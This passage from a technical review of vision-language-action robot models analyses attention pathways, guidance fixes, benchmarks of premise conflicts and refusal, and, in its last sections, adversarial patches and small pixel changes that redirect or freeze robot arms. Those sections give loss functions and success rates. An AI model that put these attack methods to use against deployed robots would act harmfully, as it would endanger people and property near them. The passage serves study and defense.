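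In the original scenes, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 rollouts with the direct pathway masked, and in 213 of 250 with the grounding pathway masked. Either pathway is usually enough when the object is in its usual place, so ordinary training does little to favor one over the other. For the same reason, an attack that only disturbs the match between words and image patches, as Yan and colleagues' cosine misalignment loss does, might have a limited effect on a model like π0.5 in a familiar scene.

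In another experiment, the image tokens attended to an instruction naming the orange juice, while the action tokens attended, through the direct pathway, to one naming a second object. In 16 of 50 rollouts, the gripper first closed where that second object had stood in training. It never did so when the action tokens attended to the orange juice instruction or to no instruction. Along with the improvement from removing the direct pathway, this is evidence that the pathway carries a remembered location.

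The two pathways do not fully separate visual information from memorized behavior. The instruction tokens have already attended to the image by the time the action tokens attend to them, so the direct pathway carries some visual information. The image tokens may also carry some memorized behavior, since the arm still went to the old place in 61 rollouts with the direct pathway masked.

Masking the direct pathway did not help π0, whose gripper still closed at the old location in 198 of 200 rollouts. Removing a shortcut helps only if the model has another way to find the object, and π0's grounding pathway is a weak substitute. When Zhang and colleagues changed the object's name in the instruction, the image tokens showing the named objects changed more than the rest of the image in π0.5 but less in π0.

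### Pathway-Separated Guidance

The masks also suggest a correction. Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG) leaves π0.5's weights alone and changes the velocity v, the direction in which each flow-matching step moves the noisy action chunk. At every step it computes v three times: normally, with the image tokens of the main camera unable to attend to the names of objects, and with the action tokens unable to attend to the instruction. The differences measure what each pathway contributes:

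v_g = v − v[no grounding pathway]

v_d = v − v[no direct pathway]

ṽ = v + a · v_g − b · v_d, with a = 5 and b = 1.

Suppose the butter has moved to the left, its old place is on the right, and positive numbers mean rightward motion. The normal velocity is +0.40. It would be +0.50 without the grounding pathway and +0.15 without the direct one, so their contributions are v_g = −0.10 and v_d = +0.25. PSG gives 0.40 + 5 × (−0.10) − 0.25 = −0.35, and the arm moves left toward the butter.

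CAG scales the two contributions together, so it cannot strengthen one pathway and weaken the other. If the contributions add up, the prediction without an instruction is +0.25, and the instruction as a whole adds +0.15. At CAG's usual strength of 1.5, the prediction becomes 0.25 + 1.5 × 0.15 = +0.475, so the arm moves right faster than before. CAG helps when the instruction's overall effect is in the correct direction, as it was for the orange juice, which π0.5 reached in 94% of rollouts with CAG and 28% without.

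Across all ten LIBERO-Object tasks with swapped objects, PSG raised the share of rollouts in which the gripper first closed on the named object from 22.0% to 52.6%, and task success from 16.6% to 40.8%. With CAG, the gripper first closed on the named object in 26.6% of rollouts, and task success was 16.4%. On the ordinary LIBERO tasks, PSG lowered success by 1.5 percentage points, to 95.2%, a much smaller loss than with CAG. Each prediction took about 0.25 seconds with PSG, instead of 0.16.

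The researchers chose the values of a and b partly on rollouts that they later included in the evaluation. With every task and starting state used for tuning excluded, reaches still rose from 18.2% to 42.5% and success from 13.9% to 28.2%.

The gains from PSG depend on the model's existing grounding. Without PSG, π0.5 never reached the moved milk, but with it the model did so in 46 of 50 rollouts. PSG gave no improvement for the barbecue sauce, whose name draws no particular attention to the right object. On π0, PSG produced six reaches in 500 rollouts and no completed tasks.

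Distance also limits how much PSG helps. When Zhang and colleagues moved LIBERO-Goal objects more than 30 centimetres, PSG raised the share of trials in which the robot reached the object from 24% to 50%, but the success rate rose only from 6% to 13%. Replacing the model's own grounding signal with a push in the object's true direction raised the reach rate to 81% and the success rate to 18%. At that range, the robot also has trouble finishing the task after it has reached the object.

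Chen and colleagues change the training data instead, adding demonstrations in which the same instruction calls for different movements in different scenes. The model must be able to tell the scenes apart. Their first attempt mirrored LIBERO-Object scenes from front to back, which left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%. With better-chosen layouts, π0.5's success with swapped objects rose from 36% to 59% in simulation. With the same number of demonstrations on a real UR5e arm, success with objects in new positions rose from 3 to 35 of 40 trials.

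### VLA-Trace: similar cuts in familiar scenes

In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) had already masked similar connections in π0.5 and OpenVLA, but on ordinary LIBERO tasks. The table gives success rates in simulation.

| Model and masked connection | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, none | 98.5% | 99.5% | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| π0.5, action tokens to text | 99.0% | 98.0% | 96.5% | 39.0% |
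| π0.5, between image and text | 77.0% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, none | 75.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 58.0% |
| OpenVLA, action tokens to text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On these results alone, the direct pathway in π0.5 looks nearly useless outside the Long suite, and even there the instruction's words may matter little. Masking all text lowers π0.5's success rate by about 14 percentage points on average over the four suites, but masking only the instruction tokens lowers it by 1.3. Most of the loss seems to come from masking the markers around the instruction. Swapping objects distinguished the shortcut from grounding, which this test could not do because both produce the same behavior in a familiar scene.

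OpenVLA's image patches come before the text, and each token can attend only to earlier ones, so the patches never receive the object's name. Image and instruction have to be combined in the text tokens, and masking those tokens removes the combined information along with the words. OpenVLA's collapse under masking therefore does not mean that it follows instructions more faithfully. π0.5's grounding pathway does not exist in the same form in OpenVLA, so PSG could not be transferred to it unchanged.

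### Attention recalibration and ICBench

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration*, instead assume that the words receive too little attention. They built a test set called ICBench from 30 LIBERO tasks, keeping each scene unchanged but making the instruction contradict it in one of four ways: a wrong attribute for the object ("white bowl" for a black one), a wrong attribute for the destination, both at once, or an impossible spatial relation such as "under the table". Their score is the success rate with the normal instruction minus the rate at which the robot still completes the original task with the contradictory one. A score near zero means the contradiction made little difference.

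OpenVLA-OFT still completed the original task in 90% to 100% of simulated rollouts, π0.5 in 88% to 98% and π0 in 76% to 98%. These results are weaker evidence that the models ignored language than they appear, because a person asked for a white bowl might reasonably pick up the only bowl on the table. "Under the table" is a better test, since it can't reasonably be read as "on top of the table".

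The paper's remedy, Instruction-Guided Attention Recalibration (IGAR), identifies attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their relevance. In selected heads, it reduces the attention on text sinks to 60% of its original value and redistributes the amount removed among the other text tokens. For example, if the image receives 0.60 of the attention, a text sink 0.30 and the remaining words 0.10, IGAR lowers the sink to 0.18, raises the remaining words to 0.22 and leaves the image at 0.60. The formula therefore only moves attention between text tokens, although the paper presents IGAR as a correction for the dominance of vision.

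On LIBERO-Goal with impossible spatial relations, completion of the original task fell from 90.2% to 58.4% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 76.4% to 36.4% for π0, but rose slightly for π0.5, from 93.6% to 96.2%. The π0 result does not test the recalibration described above, because the researchers used a different, contrastive method for that model. Success with normal instructions hardly changed for any of the three models, so general damage to the policy is unlikely to explain the falls. On a real Franka arm, π0 with the correction hovered or grasped at nothing when given a contradictory instruction, but the paper reports no success counts for this single task.

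### How far attention and masking show a cause

An attention map shows where information could flow, but the action may not depend on that information. Masking the direct pathway in π0.5 made the model reach for the moved object more than twice as often, yet the action tokens' attention to that object barely changed.

Experiments that change the instruction in the middle of a task support the same conclusion. *Escaping the instruction blackhole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* (2026) describes π0 and π0.5 rollouts in which attention to the instruction stayed between 92% and 120% of its starting level while the instruction stopped affecting the movement. In one case the new instruction named a cabinet, and "cabinet" remained the most attended word, but all 16 action chunks sampled at that moment still took the arm to the bowl on the stove. Giving the words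 more attention would probably not have helped. *DeRail* (2026) instead measures how far a new instruction shifts attention across the image, and that shift was about half as large after 24 steps as at the start.

Masking is better evidence because it intervenes in the computation. However, it may put the network in a state that never occurred in training, so a failure may only mean that the mask broke something. Shi and colleagues therefore treat their results only as evidence that a pathway is necessary under that particular mask. Damage is an unlikely explanation for the result of Zhang and colleagues' direct cut, since it would not normally raise completed tasks from 15 to 81. It is a more serious concern for the grounding cut, which made the robot perform worse. But masking only the tokens of the object's name also reduced reaches to zero, while the arm still found most objects in the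 original scenes.

Activation patching tests whether inserting information is enough to change the action, by copying internal values from one run into another. Chen and colleagues replaced the state that π0.5's action tokens attend to with the state from a different task. The arm ended nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 simulated rollouts, compared with none without the replacement. It never completed the other task, and the copied state included that task's image, so the effect can't be attributed to the instruction alone.

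*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) used finer patches on π0.5 and two other models. In early and middle layers, the token for the object's name determined which object the arm reached for. In later layers, information about the object's location had spread to other text tokens, and in π0.5 to image tokens as well. The action module got most of the information it used from one to three neighbouring layers. On a real robot, π0.5 completed 67 of 100 trials when its action module could use only three of the model's 18 layers, compared with 64 for the full model.

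Patched values can also be unnatural. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) checks for this by inserting a random change of the same size, which redirected the arm no better than chance. An intervention can also change the action without producing the right one. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) notes this limit in its own measurements, which compare altered instructions with the original demonstration. The swapped objects avoid this problem because the arm has a correct place to go. Zhang and colleagues have so far masked the two pathways only in π0.5 and π0, in simulation and with one type of arm.

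## Does the robot stop when the instruction does not fit the scene?

In a premise conflict, the instruction contradicts itself, the scene or physics. The arm then has no correct place to go, unlike when someone has only moved an object, such as the butter. A standard VLA model cannot reply that the task is impossible, so the closest it can come to refusing is to keep the arm still.

*VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi et al., 2026) traces the problem to the training data. Each demonstration begins with an instruction and ends when the robot finishes the task, and some datasets leave out the moments when the arm pauses. No example shows the robot staying still in response to an instruction, so the model learns to produce an action for every input.

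Six models each received an empty instruction in 200 simulated rollouts on LIBERO-Goal. A robot counted as not having started if its arm stayed within 5 cm of its initial position, touched nothing and completed no task. No rollout met all three conditions. Five of the models completed one of the scene's ten tasks in 30.5% to 94.0% of rollouts, with π0.5 the highest. SmolVLA completed a task in only 2.5%, but the stove was the first object its gripper touched in 198 of 200.

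Impossible instructions, such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red", did not stop the arm either. Two versions of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 moved every time they received one, and they completed a task nobody had requested in 61.0% and 73.0% of rollouts. The same models did follow instructions that named a different but feasible task in the same scene, completing it in 92.0% and 96.0% of rollouts.

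### Four kinds of premise conflict

*ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) is a larger test that alters LIBERO instructions but leaves the scenes unchanged. For example, the original task might be to put a bowl on a plate, with the bowl to the left of the plate and a wine bottle nearby. The table shows how each of the benchmark's four families of conflict could arise in this scene, and how often, on average, eight models still completed the original task.

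| Family | Example of a conflict | Original task completed (simulation) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-internal | "Put the bowl on the plate and leave the bowl where it is" | 69.9% |
| Object-grounding | "Put the teapot on the plate", with no teapot in the scene | 64.3% |
| Spatial-relation | "Put the bowl that is right of the plate on the plate" | 51.0% |
| Physical-feasibility | "Put the bowl inside the wine bottle" | 46.6% |

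The benchmark has 1,413 cases, each given with and without a prompt to check the premises first, which makes 2,826 tasks. Tasks have one or more steps, and their instructions contain one or more conflicts. Each model attempted every task from five starting states. Hou and colleagues paired each of these rollouts with a valid one, in which the same model received the original instruction in the same starting state.

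The next table gives the results without the prompt. The last three columns compare the robot's movements in the two rollouts of each pair.

| Model | Valid task completed | Original task completed under conflict | Target approach | Early path similarity | Reduced movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 78.7% | 22.5% | 76.5% | 78.4% | 27.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.3% | 71.1% | 89.4% | 88.6% | 6.7% |
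| π0 | 93.1% | 57.6% | 86.9% | 83.8% | 8.0% |
| π0-FAST | 83.4% | 44.8% | 85.2% | 88.6% | 10.2% |
| π0.5 | 94.5% | 77.2% | 89.1% | 85.9% | 6.9% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 92.1% | 63.2% | 86.9% | 86.6% | 10.1% |
| VLA-JEPA | 99.0% | 69.1% | 89.6% | 87.6% | 13.2% |
| UniVLA | 84.1% | 59.5% | 88.5% | 88.6% | 9.5% |

Completing the original task can reflect a reasonable interpretation of the request, as with the white bowl in ICBench. That is harder to argue for physical conflicts, but π0.5 still completed the original task in 59.0% of them. When instructions contradicted themselves, it completed the original task 93.8% of the time, almost the same as its 95.0% on the matching valid tasks.

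### Why a failed task is not a refusal

Judged by completed tasks alone, OpenVLA looks like the most cautious of the eight models. The movement measures suggest otherwise.

- **Target approach** is how much closer the gripper came to the original object under the conflict, divided by how much closer it came in the valid rollout (capped at 100%).
- **Early path similarity** covers the first 20 actions. It equals exp(−D/10), where D is the average distance in centimetres between the two paths after alignment.
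- **Reduced movement** is 0% if the robot's actions were as large as in the valid rollout, and 100% if the arm did not move.

In an invented example, the gripper starts 30 cm from the bowl in the valid rollout, comes within 2 cm, grasps the bowl and puts it on the plate. When the instruction is changed to refer to a teapot that isn't there, the gripper comes within 6 cm of the bowl, closes without grasping anything and hovers until time runs out. It moved 24 cm closer to the bowl, compared with 28 cm in the valid rollout, so target approach is 24/28, or 86%. If the early paths were 1.5 cm apart on average, their similarity is exp(−0.15), also 86%. If the average action size fell from 2.0 to 1.8, reduced movement is 10%. The robot failed the task, but it still reached for the bowl and missed. If it had refused, target approach would be near 0% and reduced movement near 100%.

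Hou and colleagues call this pattern Failed Persistence. The robot does not complete the original task but keeps acting as if it were pursuing it. They measured this only on pairs in which the model had completed the valid task and failed under the conflict. Across models, average target approach in these pairs ranged from 58.6% to 74.1%, while reduced movement was only 13.3% to 37.0%. For OpenVLA, the figures were 68.7% and 37.0%.

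Early path similarity was also high in these pairs, at 65.3% to 84.5%, but it is weak evidence by itself because both paths start at the same point. If the arm in the valid rollout moved 10 cm in a straight line at a steady speed, an arm that never moved would still score at least 60%. The low values for reduced movement rule out the possibility that the robot mostly stood still. Individual results also varied widely, so some failures may have been real departures from the task. Hou and colleagues do not claim that every failure was persistence.

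### Telling the model to check first

The second version of each ConflictVLA-Bench task begins with a prompt to check whether the premises are valid and to hold back if they are not. No model changed in the intended direction on all the movement measures. With this prompt, π0-FAST completed the original task 20.8 percentage points less often under conflict, but its success on valid tasks fell by 38.8 points. For OpenVLA, the drops were 5.4 and 20.2 points. The prompt seems to have disrupted both models in general, since success fell more on valid tasks than on invalid ones.

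Jang and colleagues got a similar result with a simpler prefix, "if no task is given do not move". It never kept the arm still in any of their six models. Adding the prefix to ordinary instructions cut SmolVLA's success rate from 75.5% to 1.0%. These models learned to treat text as a description of a task, so a condition on whether to act is unfamiliar input to them.

Prompts work much better on models that answer in words. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models that write plans for a robot, using 1,250 still images and 6,069 instructions that the planner should refuse or question. Some instructions named a missing object. Others were vague ("Move that over there"), depended on unknown preferences ("Hand me my favorite drink") or needed a sense the robot lacked ("Does the orange smell bad?").

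By default, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on 39.0% of the instructions, while Google's robotics planner, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, abstained on 16.5%. On average, six models abstained 41.3% of the time when an object was missing, but only 2.6% of the time when several objects fitted the description. GPT-5.4's most common failure was picking one plausible target without asking, and it sometimes invented an object. More reasoning effort made abstention rarer, perhaps because it helped the model find a workaround.

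Adding an explicit abstention policy and a few examples to the prompt raised the robotics planner's abstention rate from 18.2% to 93.6% on a subset of 1,000 instructions. However, every instruction in the benchmark calls for abstention, so a planner that refused everything would score 100%. The test therefore can't measure how many valid requests the new prompt would block, and blocking valid requests was the main drawback of prompting in ConflictVLA-Bench.

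### Training a model to refuse

The obvious fix is to add examples of staying still to the training data. Jang and colleagues replaced 15% of the instructions used to fine-tune GR00T N1.7 with empty, neutral or random text, and made staying still the correct action for those examples. They trained three models this way, each with a different random seed. In 1,800 simulated rollouts with such text, the models never completed a task and almost never touched anything, although in two of the three the arm often drifted by more than 5 cm. Success on ordinary instructions did not fall.

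But when an instruction named an absent object, all three models started every time and completed some task in 66% to 70% of rollouts, compared with 63.5% without the extra training. They had learned to recognize non-tasks by their wording, but still moved the arm when the instruction contained a verb and an object.

Jang and colleagues also tried a gate outside the model. It computes the first action chunk twice, with and without the instruction, and holds the arm still if the two differ by no more than the model's usual random variation. In five of the six models, the gate held the arm still in at least 96% of rollouts with empty or meaningless text. With π0.5, it blocked 22.0% of valid instructions and let through 34.0% of rollouts with the instruction "xxx". The gate detects only whether the words change the movement, so it will let through an impossible request that changes it.

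*Do What?* (Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) describes Instruct-Verify-and-Act (IVA), a system trained on false requests that look like real ones. IVA can output text as well as actions. When asked to open the middle bottle in a scene with only a drawer, it replies that it can't find a bottle and asks whether the user means the middle drawer. If the request is absurd, such as opening "the top elephant", it replies that the object is missing and ends the exchange.

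The IVA tests covered nine tasks in RLBench, another simulator. IVA detected every request for a plausible but absent object. It also detected all the absurd requests on seven tasks and 80% of them on the other two. The baseline model, which had no training in replying to false requests, detected none. IVA completed 42.7% of valid tasks and the baseline 38.7%, a difference within the margin of error. Learning to refuse therefore did no visible harm to IVA's performance on valid tasks, but both models failed more than half of them. On the jar-closing task, IVA completed none of the valid requests, although it recognised every false one. The false requests were also short and of the same two kinds as in training.

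*RationalVLA* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) splits the work between a vision-language model and a separate movement policy. The vision-language model outputs either a token that passes a goal to the policy or a token that stops it. Training included over 14,000 faulty instructions, including references to missing colours and objects as well as unsafe and nonsensical commands. In one simulated example, an older VLA model was told to lift an orange block that wasn't there. It put a red block in the cabinet instead, then failed the next instruction, to lift the red block from the table. RationalVLA rejected the first instruction and completed the rest.

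On a real robot arm, each trial consisted of a faulty instruction followed by a valid one in unfamiliar wording. RationalVLA succeeded in 80.0% of trials, while the same kind of movement policy with GPT-4o as a filter succeeded in 8.3%. Most of that gap probably has little to do with refusal, because the success rates were already 85.0% and 16.7% when the wording was unfamiliar but there was no faulty instruction. In simulation, the GPT-4o filter almost removed the harm done by a faulty first instruction. The success rate on the next task was 64.3% after a faulty instruction and 65.2% without one.

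A refusal option can also make a robot give up too soon. *VLN-NF* (2026) studies robots that search a building for an object that may not be there. Simply adding a "not found" action could lead the robot to use it before searching properly. A robot arm at a table faces a milder version of this problem when another object hides the target.

### When the instruction changes halfway

A user may also change the instruction to another feasible task after the robot has started, so that its current movement no longer fits. *DeRail* tested this in simulation by switching from one task to another. On LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 completed the new task in 90.0% of rollouts when the switch came at step 10, but in 34.4% when it came at step 25. For OpenVLA-OFT, the rates were 41.1% and 12.2%. The researchers discarded any actions left over from the old chunk, so the robot was not just finishing a movement it had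 already computed.

In a failure called trajectory hijacking, the policy continues its old task instead of following a new instruction, or sometimes switches to a third task whose usual path runs nearby. In the demonstrations, a gripper that is already close to an object nearly always goes on to grasp it, so the current image favours these tasks over the new one. For the same reason, the policy often failed to stop when told to "remain still" during a task, even after fine-tuning on that instruction, and a gripper near an object tended to go on and grasp it.

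The proposed remedy, Counterfactual Action Steering, resembles CAG but contrasts the new instruction with those for competing tasks instead of with no instruction. The correction grows stronger as the gripper nears the paths demonstrated for a competing task.

In CALVIN, another simulator, steering raised π0.5's success from 5.8% to 54.6% for switches between steps 15 and 21, but only from 0.8% to 14.2% for switches between steps 21 and 27. On a real arm told to pick up one coloured block and then the other, π0 succeeded in 2 to 7 of 20 trials per setting without steering and 10 to 15 with it. Steering requires knowing the competing tasks in advance and having demonstrations of them.

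More training may reduce the problem without such steering. *GE-Act 2.0* (AgiBot Research Team, 2026) describes a model that predicts future images and then works out the actions that would lead to them. When the command changed after the gripper had approached an object, earlier, weaker variants often continued the old movement. The final model was trained on up to 30,000 hours of robot data. In a demonstration on a real robot, it switched from a green cup to a blue one and then to an orange one, each time when the gripper was already at the previous cup. It moved briefly toward the old target before turning away. In another demonstration, the command changed both the cup and the arm, and the robot withdrew its right arm and used its left. The paper presents these demonstrations as illustrations and gives no success counts. In each case the robot had a new object to pick up, so they do not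 test whether it would stop on command.

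## How can a change to the camera image steer the arm?

The failures described so far occurred with genuine camera images, but an attacker can also alter the image, using methods that researchers first developed against image classifiers. A classifier fails when any wrong label becomes more probable than the right one. OpenVLA also chooses among labels, called action bins, but shifting its choice to the next bin hardly changes the movement, so the arm still reaches the bowl.

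An attack on a robot needs to cause errors that are large or consistently in the same direction. An error of 0.05 on one axis, about six bins, adds up to 5 units over 100 steps if its direction stays the same. If the direction varied at random, the typical total would be 0.05 × √100 = 0.5 units. A patch that stays in view also biases the corrections the robot could make from an unaltered image.

### Normalised action discrepancy

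A failure rate does not tell how far an attack moved the arm from its proper course. Wang and colleagues therefore also report the normalised action discrepancy (NAD), which divides each error by the largest error possible at that moment:

NAD = (1/n) · Σᵢ |aᵢ′ − aᵢ| / dᵢ.

Here aᵢ is the correct value on axis i, aᵢ′ is the value the model outputs under attack, dᵢ is the distance from aᵢ to the farther end of the axis's range, and n is the number of axes attacked.

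Suppose the range is −1 to 1 and the correct value is 0.3. The farthest bound is −1, so the greatest possible error is 1.3. With a bin width of 0.0078, an output in the next bin has a discrepancy of 0.0078/1.3, or 0.6%. An output of −0.35 has a discrepancy of 0.65/1.3, or 50%, and an output of −1 has a discrepancy of 100%. The division matters because the greatest possible error varies between steps. If the correct value were 0, for example, it would be 1.

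### Three objectives for a patch

To make an adversarial patch, the attacker pastes a small image into the camera picture, runs the model and computes a loss from its output. The attacker then uses the gradient of that loss to adjust the patch's pixels so that the loss falls, and repeats the process many times without changing the model's weights. The patch's effect on the robot depends on the loss, and Wang and colleagues tried three losses.

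The first aims for the largest possible error. On each attacked axis, the target is the farthest bound, −1 in the example. The loss compares this target with the model's average output:

y_soft = Σ_b p_b · y_b

L = Σᵢ (y_soft,ᵢ − y_far,ᵢ)²,

where p_b is the probability of bin b given the patched image and y_b is the movement that the bin stands for.

The average makes the size of the error count. Imagine that a patch moves half of the probability from 0.3 into the neighbouring bin. A classifier's loss would treat this exactly like moving half of it to −1, because either way the correct bin keeps a probability of 0.5. The average output distinguishes the two cases. In the first it is about 0.296, and the loss is 1.296², or 1.68, almost the same as the 1.69 before the attack. In the second it is −0.35, and the loss drops to 0.42. (Wang and colleagues rescale each axis to run from 0 to 1, which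 changes these numbers but not the comparison.)

The second objective aims for the wrong direction. It treats the three position shifts as one arrow in space, a for the correct shift and a′ for the attacked one:

L = α · cos(a′, a) + β / ‖a′ − a‖,

with α and β as weights. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. If the correct shift is 0.3 along x, a shift of 0.3 along y scores 0 on the cosine and a shift of −0.3 along x scores −1. The other term shrinks as the two shifts move apart.

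The third objective aims for an action that the attacker has chosen. It is the model's ordinary training loss with the attacker's target t in place of the demonstrated action:

L = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ).

In the experiments, the target was always 0 on one or more axes. In the example Wang and colleagues plot, the arm's range of motion along x shrank. A constant target like this can restrict the arm's movement, but it can't send the gripper to a particular wrong bowl. None of the three losses refers to an object, so these patches attack the movement directly and are not grounding attacks in the strict sense.

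### Why one patch works in many frames

The attacker optimises one patch against the average loss over a whole dataset of images and instructions. Pixel changes that help the attack in some frames but hurt it in others cancel out, so the changes that accumulate are those that help in nearly every frame. The software also shears and rotates the patch at random during optimisation, which makes the attack less dependent on exact placement.

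Some of the finished patches look strikingly like the joints of a robot arm. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that training on a few robots, seen from a few camera positions, has made the models unusually sensitive to arm-like shapes. This is consistent with the attention maps in *ADVLA* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025), which show that OpenVLA's vision encoders focus mostly on the arm.

### Results in the simulator

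Wang and colleagues built one group of patches using the copy of OpenVLA fine-tuned for LIBERO-Long. They tested these patches on that copy and on the copies fine-tuned for Spatial, Object and Goal, with 500 rollouts per suite. They placed each patch where it covered neither the robot nor any object, so an obstructed view does not obviously explain the failures.

The usual mean failure rate was 23.5%, or 28.3% with random noise. The largest-error patch raised it to 99.8% when it attacked only the x shift and to 100% when it attacked all three position shifts. The wrong-direction patch raised it to 89.7%. If every rollout that would have failed without the wrong-direction patch also failed with it, the patch caused about 87% of the otherwise successful rollouts to fail.

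The results that the paper labels "physical" also come from simulation. Wang and colleagues built these patches with the general-purpose OpenVLA and images from BridgeData V2, then tested them in LIBERO on the same four copies of the model. The results measure how well a patch carries over from real training images to a simulator and a related model.

The next table compares the two groups of patches on LIBERO-Object, where the model fails least without an attack. It includes a control that uses the classifier's objective, which only lowers the probability of the correct bin.

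| Objective and attacked axes | NAD, patch from LIBERO | Failure on Object | NAD, patch from BridgeData V2 | Failure on Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | – | 11.6% | – | 11.6% |
| Random noise | – | 14.8% | – | 14.8% |
| Classifier's objective, x | 14.1% | 99.0% | 26.7% | 60.8% |
| Classifier's objective, x, y and z | 11.4% | 98.8% | 23.8% | 56.4% |
| Largest error, x | 21.0% | 99.2% | 32.6% | 98.8% |
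| Largest error, x, y and z | 17.9% | 100% | 27.7% | 100% |
| Wrong direction, x, y and z | 14.5% | 77.8% | 26.9% | 57.0% |

All the failure rates come from simulation. With patches built from LIBERO, the classifier's objective worked about as well as the largest-error objective. Its loss does not favour distant bins, but the outputs still moved beyond the neighbouring ones. For a correct value of 0.3, a discrepancy of 14.1% is an error of about 0.18, or 23 bins. An attack using the classifier's objective could fail by moving the output only to a neighbouring bin, but OpenVLA was fragile enough that this seldom happened.

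The objectives differed when the patch came from BridgeData V2, where the largest-error patch kept nearly all of its effect and the other two lost much of theirs. The wrong-direction objective did no better than the classifier's objective, so accounting for geometry was not enough by itself to make the attack stronger.

Wang and colleagues attribute the higher discrepancies for BridgeData V2 to the greater variety of its real images, which leaves more room for large errors. The higher discrepancies do not necessarily mean that the patches were stronger, since the failure rates on Object were the same or lower.

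### Axes that matter less

Wang and colleagues used the chosen-action patches to attack one axis at a time. With patches built from LIBERO, setting the target to 0 for any single position shift gave a mean failure rate above 99%. Doing the same for rotation about the x axis gave a mean of 67.6%, and only 37.4% on LIBERO-Object. They attribute the lower rates to this rotation being redundant in many of the tasks. For example, a gripper that picks up a can from above and lowers it into a basket hardly needs to roll, so suppressing the roll has little effect.

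Redundancy explains less of the pattern for the patches built from BridgeData V2. Targeting rotation about x produced a failure rate of 58.6%, while targeting the z shift produced only 51.0%, even though no robot can lift a can without moving vertically. Presumably the patches targeting the z shift often failed to hold it at 0. The gripper had the highest failure rate of any single target, 88.6%, probably because a gripper stuck in one state cannot both grasp and release.

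### How much of the effect comes from covering the image?

Random noise added less than five percentage points to the failure rate in Wang and colleagues' test, but the effect of noise depends on the patch's size and position. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) compares the largest-error and wrong-direction patches with a new one, called EDPA, on OpenVLA in LIBERO. The three patches' results differed only marginally. EDPA raised the mean failure rate by 74.7 percentage points over the clean condition but by 53.0 points over a noise patch, so noise alone must have accounted for nearly 22 points, more than a quarter of the increase. Without a noise control, researchers could attribute to the attack failures that any sticker would cause.

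### The trials on a real arm

Wang and colleagues also tested a largest-error patch on a real UR10e arm with a single fixed webcam, without adapting the patch to this robot. They report an attack success rate of over 43% in 100 trials of grasping, placing and manipulating objects, and say the arm moved erratically in the successful attacks.

The paper reports no failure rate for the same trials without a patch, so the effect of the attack is uncertain. If the robot never failed without the patch, the patch caused failure in 43% of the trials. If it would have failed in 20% of them anyway and the 43% counts all failures, the patch caused 29% of the trials that would have succeeded to fail ((43 − 20)/80). With 100 trials, the true failure rate could also plausibly be anywhere from about 33% to 53%. The experiment is good evidence that the effect can survive outside a simulator, but poor evidence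 of how often it does.

### Patches against flow-matching models

An earlier benchmark had found π0, which has no action bins, much more robust than OpenVLA to simple attacks. Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, argue that those attacks ignored how the model produces its actions. Their patch maximises the change in the velocity v at the first of π0's ten flow-matching steps:

L = ‖v(A, o⁺) − v(A, o)‖²,

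where A is the chunk of noise, o is the genuine observation and o⁺ is the same observation with the patch. The patch covers about 2% of the wrist camera's image, where a sticker 2 to 3 cm wide on the gripper would appear.

An early error can grow because each step starts from the previous step's result. If the first velocity is wrong by 0.5, the chunk is off by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 after that step, and the network computes all nine remaining velocities from a chunk that is already wrong. Tae and Lee tested this by supplying the patched image at one early step and the clean image at all the others. The deviation first shrank, then grew about threefold.

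In simulation with white-box access, the patch made π0 fail 99.8% of the LIBERO tasks it could otherwise solve, averaged over the four suites. Tae and Lee also report that the patch made π0.5 fail essentially all solvable tasks. The tasks failed even though the attack left the main camera's image and the joint measurements unchanged.

Optimising the patch against the first three steps together worked less well, averaging 77.5% with large differences between repetitions. Tae and Lee attribute this to conflicting gradients, since the pixel changes that increase the error at the first step tend to reduce it at the last. That can't be the whole explanation, because they also found that the gradients of neighbouring steps largely agree.

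### Changes too small to see

All these patches are conspicuous. A norm-bounded perturbation spreads the change over the image instead and limits how much any pixel may differ:

|x′ − x| ≤ ε for every pixel.

Researchers usually write the limit, ε, as a fraction of the maximum brightness of 255. With ε = 4/255, a pixel with a brightness of 120 can take any value from 116 to 124.

*FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used changes within this limit to make a robot stop moving. The attack tries to make the model output the token that means "do nothing" in OpenVLA or "end of output" in the other two models tested, SpatialVLA and π0. (The original π0 outputs no tokens, so the version tested was probably π0-FAST.) The attacker has white-box access to the model but doesn't know what instruction the user will give, so the altered image has to work with many instructions.

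The optimisation has two levels:

min over x′ of [ max over p of L(x′, p) ],

where L is low when the freezing token is probable, x′ stays within the pixel limit, and p ranges over rewordings of a set of instructions. On the inner level, the software replaces influential words with synonyms and keeps each replacement that makes freezing less likely. The outer level then changes the image so that the model freezes even with these stubborn instructions. The synonyms come from a dictionary and ignore context, so some instructions drift into nonsense. They serve only as practice material, because the attacker never alters what the user says.

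The table gives the share of altered images that froze the model, averaged over the four LIBERO suites.

| Change within 4/255 | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 8.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Optimised for one instruction | 17.0% | 20.1% | 2.5% |
| Optimised for 20 varied instructions | 93.4% | 70.1% | 49.1% |
| The same, with stubborn rewordings (*FreezeVLA*) | 95.4% | 73.3% | 59.8% |

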